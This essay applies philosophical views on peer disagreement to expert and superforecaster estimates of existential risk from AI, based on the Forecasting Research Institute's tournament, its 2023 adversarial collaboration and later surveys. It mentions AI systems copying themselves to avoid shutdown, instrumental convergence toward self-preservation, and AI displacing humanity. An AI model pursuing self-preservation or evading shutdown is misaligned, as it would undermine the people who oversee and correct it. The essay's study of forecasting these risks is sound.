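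Kelly can resist this argument at two points, because he denies that two reasonable peers always have to revise, and he thinks that someone who recognises what the evidence supports is justified in believing that the evidence supports it. Cohen replies that Right no longer knows she judged correctly once an equally capable person disagrees. That may be true, but she could have better grounds than Wrong without knowing that she is right.

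Cohen argues that even this would not be enough. You might have better grounds for trusting your thermometer than I have for trusting mine, without having grounds for thinking that yours works better, because you may know nothing about mine. Likewise, Right needs a reason to think that her judgement is better than Wrong's.

Cohen is much less confident about Wrong. The original evidence supports 0.2 and so does Right's opinion, so Wrong may have to move all the way to 0.2. Cohen concedes that equal weighting may therefore hold only for someone who began with a rational credence. If both peers then respond rationally, Wrong will arrive at the credence that the original evidence supports just as Right abandons it. Cohen explains this by saying that only Right has received misleading evidence.

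He tentatively suggests a way to keep Wrong at 0.5. If Wrong is generally rational, his arriving at 0.8 might be some evidence for 0.8, at least if his mistake was not obvious. But Cohen rejects Christensen's excuse that a rule about disagreement cannot be expected to correct earlier mistakes. The total evidence view covers what Wrong should do about his mistake, so an equal weight view that doesn't is incomplete.

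If Cohen's concession stands, Kelly was correct that Right and Wrong should not move equally far. Kelly would still keep Right closer to 0.2 than Cohen would.

### Whether your credence already includes the evidence

Gregory Lewis argues that people do worse when they combine peers' opinions with their own view of the evidence than when they rely on the opinions alone. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives the example of Adam and Beatrice, peers who have discussed at length whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, knows only these two figures about the tree, so he should settle on 0.6. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same.

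One way to measure the error in a credence is to square its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If the tree is an oak, Adam's error is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver's is 0.16. If it isn't an oak, their average is 0.40 and Oliver's error is 0.36. So Oliver does better on average than someone who picks Adam's or Beatrice's credence at random. Adam could do better than Oliver over many trees if he could tell, more often than not, which of them was right, himself or Beatrice.

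Lewis thinks a peer can't do this. Adam's 0.8 already reflects everything he has noticed about the tree. If he averages it with Beatrice's figure and then adjusts the result because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts the leaves twice. This is the reverse of Kelly's old worry about double counting.

People can also count each other's evidence twice. Suppose Beatrice moves to 0.6 after talking to Adam. Charlie, who has independently reached 0.4, then averages all three figures and gets 0.6, although the three original credences average about 0.53. Lewis therefore recommends that people report what they would think on their own separately from what they think after considering others' views.

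Others have replied to Lewis that you sometimes need to look at people's arguments to decide whether they are your peers. If Ruth learns that Omar based his forecast on a horoscope, she should trust it less. The Independence principle can allow this, because she doesn't need her own reading of the charts to know that horoscopes don't predict rain. Demoting him for giving too little weight to the falling pressure would be different, since that might be what they disagree about. So the reply shows that Ruth can't ignore Omar's reasons, but it doesn't let her demote him whenever she finds them unconvincing.

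Lewis's charge of double counting also assumes that looking at the evidence again adds nothing. In the following illustration, which none of these writers gives, each credence is an imperfect reading of what the evidence supports, converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A credence of 0.2 becomes about −1.39, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes +1.39. If the errors in the readings are independent, follow the same bell curve and are equally likely to go either way, and if no answer was more likely than another beforehand, the best estimate is the average of the readings.

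The average of −1.39 and +1.39 is 0, so the two peers should settle on 0.5. If the first person then rechecks the evidence, with an independent error, and gets 0.2 again, the average of the three readings is about −0.46, a credence of about 0.39. But if the recheck only repeats the old error, it provides no new information and the answer stays at 0.5.

Whether going back to the evidence is double counting depends on how likely you are to make the same mistake again. A defender of equal weighting can accept this, since Cohen says you need not give equal weight to a peer who has spent less time on the evidence. If the second person also rechecks independently and gets 0.8 again, both are back at 0.5.

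The calculation leaves out Kelly's main point, that judging the evidence correctly matters in itself. Suppose the evidence supports 0.2, but only the person at 0.8 rechecks, and a fresh mistake leads to 0.8 again. The same arithmetic gives about 0.61. Kelly would deny that this person, who has misread the evidence twice, has as good a reason to hold firm as someone who has read it correctly twice.

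### Disagreement about disagreement

Conciliationism also seems to undermine itself. Many capable philosophers reject it, so its own standards seem to require its supporters to become less confident in it. Lewis acknowledges that his own strong version is a minority view among epistemologists. He answers that we should be modest about everything except the rules of modesty, and admits that this is inelegant. According to Christensen's *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026), Elga also proposed that conciliationism should not apply to itself. Christensen objects that people reach their views about rationality in much the same way as their other philosophical views, so it is hard to see why they should be modest only about the others.

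Kelly didn't face this problem in 2005. He wrote that he found it unsettling that many people he knew and respected disagreed with him about disagreement, but he denied that this was a good reason to doubt his view. He thought he would not feel unsettled if he were more rational. This is consistent, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who suspects that he was wrong. The total evidence view, however, counts peers' opinions as evidence, so he should presumably now be somewhat less confident in his view when they reject it, although his arguments for it still count.

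In 2024 the philosopher J. Dixon made a version of this charge, arguing that there was no hope for conciliationism. He says that conciliationism tells peers to suspend judgement when they disagree, and that they disagree about conciliationism. He adds that peers will also disagree about the premises of any defence of the view, so they would have to suspend judgement about those too. Justin replies that peers who average their credences need not end up suspending judgement. If eight peers have a credence of 0.8 in conciliationism and two have 0.1, the average is 0.66.

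This shows that conciliationism doesn't have to undermine itself, but not that it survives the actual disagreement about it. If most experts reject the view, averaging will still count against it. Justin thinks conciliationism probably follows if evidence about your reliability should change your beliefs about the original question, but philosophers haven't settled whether it should.

In an article published in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* in March 2026, Christensen asks whether you could rationally go on following a modest view after losing confidence that it was true. He imagines a student, Modini, who is 0.95 confident that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. She lowers this to 0.75 when she learns that over 70 per cent of decision theorists agree but over 20 per cent would take only one box. She then meets more experienced students who persuade her that rational people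 ignore evidence of their own fallibility. She stays at 0.75, although she now thinks this is probably irrational.

An obvious defence is that Modini cares more about being accurate than about being rational. Christensen thinks this won't work in general, because it depends on how she measures accuracy. Suppose a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. If you measure error as the distance between a credence and the truth, a credence of 0.6 in heads has an expected error of 0.48, while certainty of heads has one of only 0.40. If you square the distances, the expected errors are 0.24 and 0.40, so 0.6 is better. Modini's fellow students could persuade her to use the first measure, and she would then expect her modest credences to be less accurate than more extreme ones.

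Christensen concludes that Modini doesn't need a theory of accuracy. Someone who learns that low oxygen has probably impaired their reasoning should become less confident in their calculations, whatever they believe about rationality. Similarly, Modini can respond rationally to evidence that she is fallible even if her theory of what makes a response rational is mistaken. On this account, losing confidence in conciliationism doesn't oblige you to stop following it. But the account implies that a rational person can hold a belief she herself considers irrational, which many philosophers think is impossible.

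## Applying the views to AI risk forecasts, 2022 to 2026

Kelly did not discuss AI in either paper, so we have to infer what his views imply for people who estimate its risks from his other cases. One well-documented disagreement to apply them to began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction, mostly about geopolitics, was 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments.

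### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute tested this suspicion in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. As *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament, and eleven concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that left the world's population or economy tiny for at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI.

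The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants wrote out reasons for their forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did.

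Both groups' estimates barely moved. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, which is still more than 160 times as high. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started to take the risk more seriously.

The groups agreed more than these figures suggest. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields (medians of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, would occur in the next thousand years, and the concerned gave a 40 per cent chance. They differed mainly about timing. The concerned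 group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute connects the gap to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

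The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two sides by about 1.2 points.

### Forecasts in 2026

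The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. The experts' overall figure was 5 per cent, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In September the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models, and their median answer was 12.3 per cent.

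These figures don't update the 2023 estimates of 20 and 0.12 per cent, which were for extinction or permanent collapse, because a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity without causing either. But the newer surveys show experts and superforecasters moving closer together about AI's effects. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the average expert rating rises from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster rating from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, and the two groups' predictions are now distributed in nearly the same way. Superforecasters are even slightly more likely than experts to expect an AI accident or attack by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

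The two groups may still disagree about existential catastrophe. In 2023 they already agreed that very powerful AI was coming this century, but their estimates of the chance that it would destroy humanity by 2100 differed more than a hundredfold.

### Two ways to split the difference

Under the equal weight view, the two median forecasters of 2023 should split the difference, but the view doesn't specify how. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 per cent is about 10.1 per cent. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, by multiplying them together and taking the square root. The odds are 0.25 to 1 for 20 per cent and about 0.0012 to 1 for 0.12 per cent, so their geometric mean is about 0.0173 to 1, or a probability of about 1.7 per cent.

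The choice of method makes little difference in Kelly's examples. For peers at 0.8 and 0.2, both methods give 0.5. For the agnostic at 0.5 and the atheist at 0.1, Kelly takes the ordinary average, 0.3, while averaging the odds would give 0.25. The results differ much more when one of the probabilities is very small. With the ordinary average, the concerned forecaster halves her estimate and the sceptic multiplies his by 84. With averaged odds, her odds fall and his rise by the same factor, about 14.

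The ordinary average makes sense if you think the two forecasters are equally likely to be the one who read the evidence correctly. The geometric mean of the odds makes sense if you think both figures are noisy readings of the same evidence, with errors as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them. The sceptic's degree of confidence barely affects the ordinary average. If he had said 0.0001 per cent, the ordinary average would still be about 10 per cent, but the geometric mean would give 0.05 per cent.

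Counting people instead of groups gives different answers again. The sceptics' final estimates ran from 0.0001 to 2 per cent and the concerned group's from 2.4 to 55 per cent. The average of all 22 estimates is about 12 per cent and the median is 2.2 per cent. As a defender of equal weighting can rightly point out, all of these figures treat the two sides equally and would require both medians to move. But somebody deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe might care a good deal whether the risk is 2 per cent or 12.

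### Which group could hold firm

On Kelly's 2005 view, a group can hold firm only if it has judged the evidence correctly. If the evidence supports about 20 per cent, the concerned participants may keep their estimate, and the sceptics should have been near 20 per cent all along. If it supports about 0.12 per cent, the sceptics may keep theirs. If it supports 3 per cent, both groups were wrong before they met. The view favours neither side until someone has settled what the evidence shows, and the two groups failed to settle that in eight weeks.

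The 2005 paper also discusses disagreement in terms of belief and disbelief. In those terms the median forecasters agree, because both believe that AI will probably not cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and they differ only in their credences.

The total evidence view uses credences, but Kelly's remark that evenly split opinion draws the reasonable credence towards 50 per cent doesn't apply here. He was thinking of peers on opposite sides of 50 per cent, and here both medians are well below it. If the disagreement drew everyone towards 50 per cent, a forecaster at 20 per cent would have to raise their estimate on learning that a group of careful people put the risk at 0.12 per cent.

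Kelly's better reason for moving still applies: a peer's disagreement makes it less certain that you read the evidence correctly. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 0.12 per cent, and a sceptic who has recognised this ends up 75 per cent confident in his own reading and 25 per cent confident in the concerned group's reading of 20 per cent. His credence should be 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 20, or about 5.1 per cent. Now suppose the evidence supports 20 per cent and a concerned forecaster has the same confidence in her reading. She should end up at about 15 per cent. Both judged the evidence correctly and are equally confident, but her estimate falls by a quarter while his rises more than fortyfold.

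So a small doubt matters much more to someone whose estimate is very low. To stay below 1 per cent, the sceptic can't give the concerned group's reading more than about a 4 per cent chance of being correct. He could reduce this effect by averaging the odds with the same weights, which would put him at about 0.45 per cent and her at about 6 per cent. Kelly doesn't say which method to use, so his view needs a rule for this just as much as equal weighting does.

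### Whether both estimates could be reasonable

Kelly rejects the uniqueness thesis, so he could in principle say that both groups are reasonable. This is tempting because the participants had different starting points. One of the concerned participants remarked that "different reference classes point to different priors", and the laws of probability don't determine whether the arrival of advanced AI is more like the arrival of earlier technologies or that of humans.

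In Kelly's example, one person has a credence of 0.7 and another has a slightly lower one. If the second person's credence is 0.65, their odds differ by a factor of about 1.3. The two groups' median forecasts differ in odds by a factor of about 200. If the groups agree about how strongly each piece of evidence counts, their prior odds must also have differed by a factor of about 200. A Bayesian who allows any coherent prior can accept that gap, but someone who allows only a modest range of reasonable credences can't. Kelly's case against uniqueness requires no more than a modest range.

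Both estimates could also be reasonable without being equally close to the truth. A sceptic who accepts that another forecaster's 20 per cent is a reasonable response to the same evidence still has to decide whether to trust his own prior over hers, and accepting that people can reasonably hold different priors does not help him decide.

### Whether the forecasters share their evidence

Kelly's argument is about people who have the same evidence and know the same arguments, and many AI experts don't meet this condition. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics. He asked about instrumental convergence, among other concepts. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as preserving themselves. It is central to many arguments for AI risk, but 63 per cent of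 the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate the risk of catastrophe.

Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity than to disagreement. If he is right, many sceptics aren't the concerned group's peers on this question, and the concerned group can give their opinions less weight. But the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between familiarity and scepticism was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. About 10 per cent of the people Field contacted responded. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it, since 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. And people who find the risk implausible may not read about it. The few safety researchers in the survey were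 slightly less familiar with some technical machine learning concepts.

The adversarial collaboration is better evidence, because its sceptics did learn the arguments. They read a series of essays arguing for concern and questioned experts from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and elsewhere, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore doesn't explain their scepticism, even if it explains that of the researchers in Field's survey.

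Rosenberg and colleagues wonder how far the two groups were relying on outlooks that are hard to put into words, which might explain the disagreement. If a superforecaster has learned from a lifetime of watching alarming predictions fail how such arguments usually turn out, he may have evidence he can't fully pass on. The case would then be more like the horse race, where each spectator has a private impression and Kelly himself thinks both should give way.

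### Track records

Past accuracy can show whether people are peers, and the Independence principle allows you to use it. The Forecasting Research Institute has checked the first 38 questions to be settled, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely.

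In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found, computer-checked proof that solved one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found, however, that median forecasts of several 2025 test scores were close to the results, although one was 20 percentage points too low.

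These misses count somewhat against the sceptics of 2023, who were mostly superforecasters and tended to expect slow change. But the two groups in the tournament were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered topics like climate technology and weapons. Participants' accuracy on those questions was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. So the record gives the concerned group a reason to doubt the sceptics' sense of how fast AI will advance, but little reason to doubt their judgement about whether it would then kill everyone.

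Pessimists have made bad predictions too. In 2022, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel urged people to defer less to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, because his record of dramatic predictions about technology was mixed at best. This is a fair reason to give one person's estimate less weight. But a list of misses chosen by a critic doesn't measure overall accuracy, and it gives little reason to discount the estimates of other people who reached high numbers in different ways.

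### Whether the opinions are independent

The even split between eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants is not evidence of how opinion divides more widely, because the institute chose the numbers. The people within each group may not have formed their opinions independently. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants, and others came through the wider effective altruism community. One sceptic complained that the concerned participants spent too much time in like-minded circles. Nine of the sceptics belonged to the much smaller community of superforecasters, and may have learned the same habits there.

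Both groups also said they would learn a lot about the risk from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. That is sensible, but it means opinions within a group will tend to move together. Kelly's advice to discount opinions with a common source therefore applies to both groups, much as it did to the philosophers from Oxford and Harvard. It also applies to the four AI models, which have presumably learned from much of the same writing, including other people's forecasts.

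### How strong the evidence is

Nobody who forecasts the effects of AI by 2100 has anything like the proof that Kelly's mathematician can set against a colleague's doubts. One concerned participant called her forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and a sceptic thought long-term forecasts very unreliable. Most research on forecasting has tested predictions no more than two years ahead. On the total evidence view, even if one group has judged the evidence correctly, it would find it hard to justify ignoring the other.

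Nobody has shown that anyone is reliably right about risks decades away, which also limits how far the concerned should move towards the sceptics. An opinion counts as evidence because the person holding it tends to be right about such things. If the sceptics' judgement is little better than guesswork at this range, the concerned have less reason to defer to it, and also less reason to trust their own.

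### Deferring to others and reporting your own view

Gregory Lewis has argued that people who worry about AI should move towards the views of more sceptical AI researchers. The effect of that advice depends on what the researchers think, and many now take the risk seriously. In a large survey that Field cites, about 40 per cent of researchers gave catastrophic outcomes from AI more than a 10 per cent chance. Someone with an estimate of 0.12 per cent who followed Lewis's principle would have to raise it. The participants in the adversarial collaboration acted as if the other side's view deserved very little weight. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but hardly anyone moved much closer to the other group's estimate.

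The participants may have had a good reason not to report a compromise. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. A median is more informative when people contribute their own judgement. If all 22 participants had adopted 10.1 per cent in the first week, the institute would have learned much less about why they disagreed, and anyone who later averaged their answers would have counted the same compromise 22 times.

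A forecaster can report 20 per cent to a survey and still believe, after considering everyone's opinions, that the risk is lower, so Lewis recommends keeping the two figures separate. Kelly's question is about what the second figure should be. The institute published a single estimate for each participant at each stage, so a sceptic who reported 0.12 per cent might privately have been prepared to act on 1 per cent, or might have given the concerned group's opinion no weight.

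The difference between the estimates may not matter for some decisions. One of the sceptics thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity as to a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.
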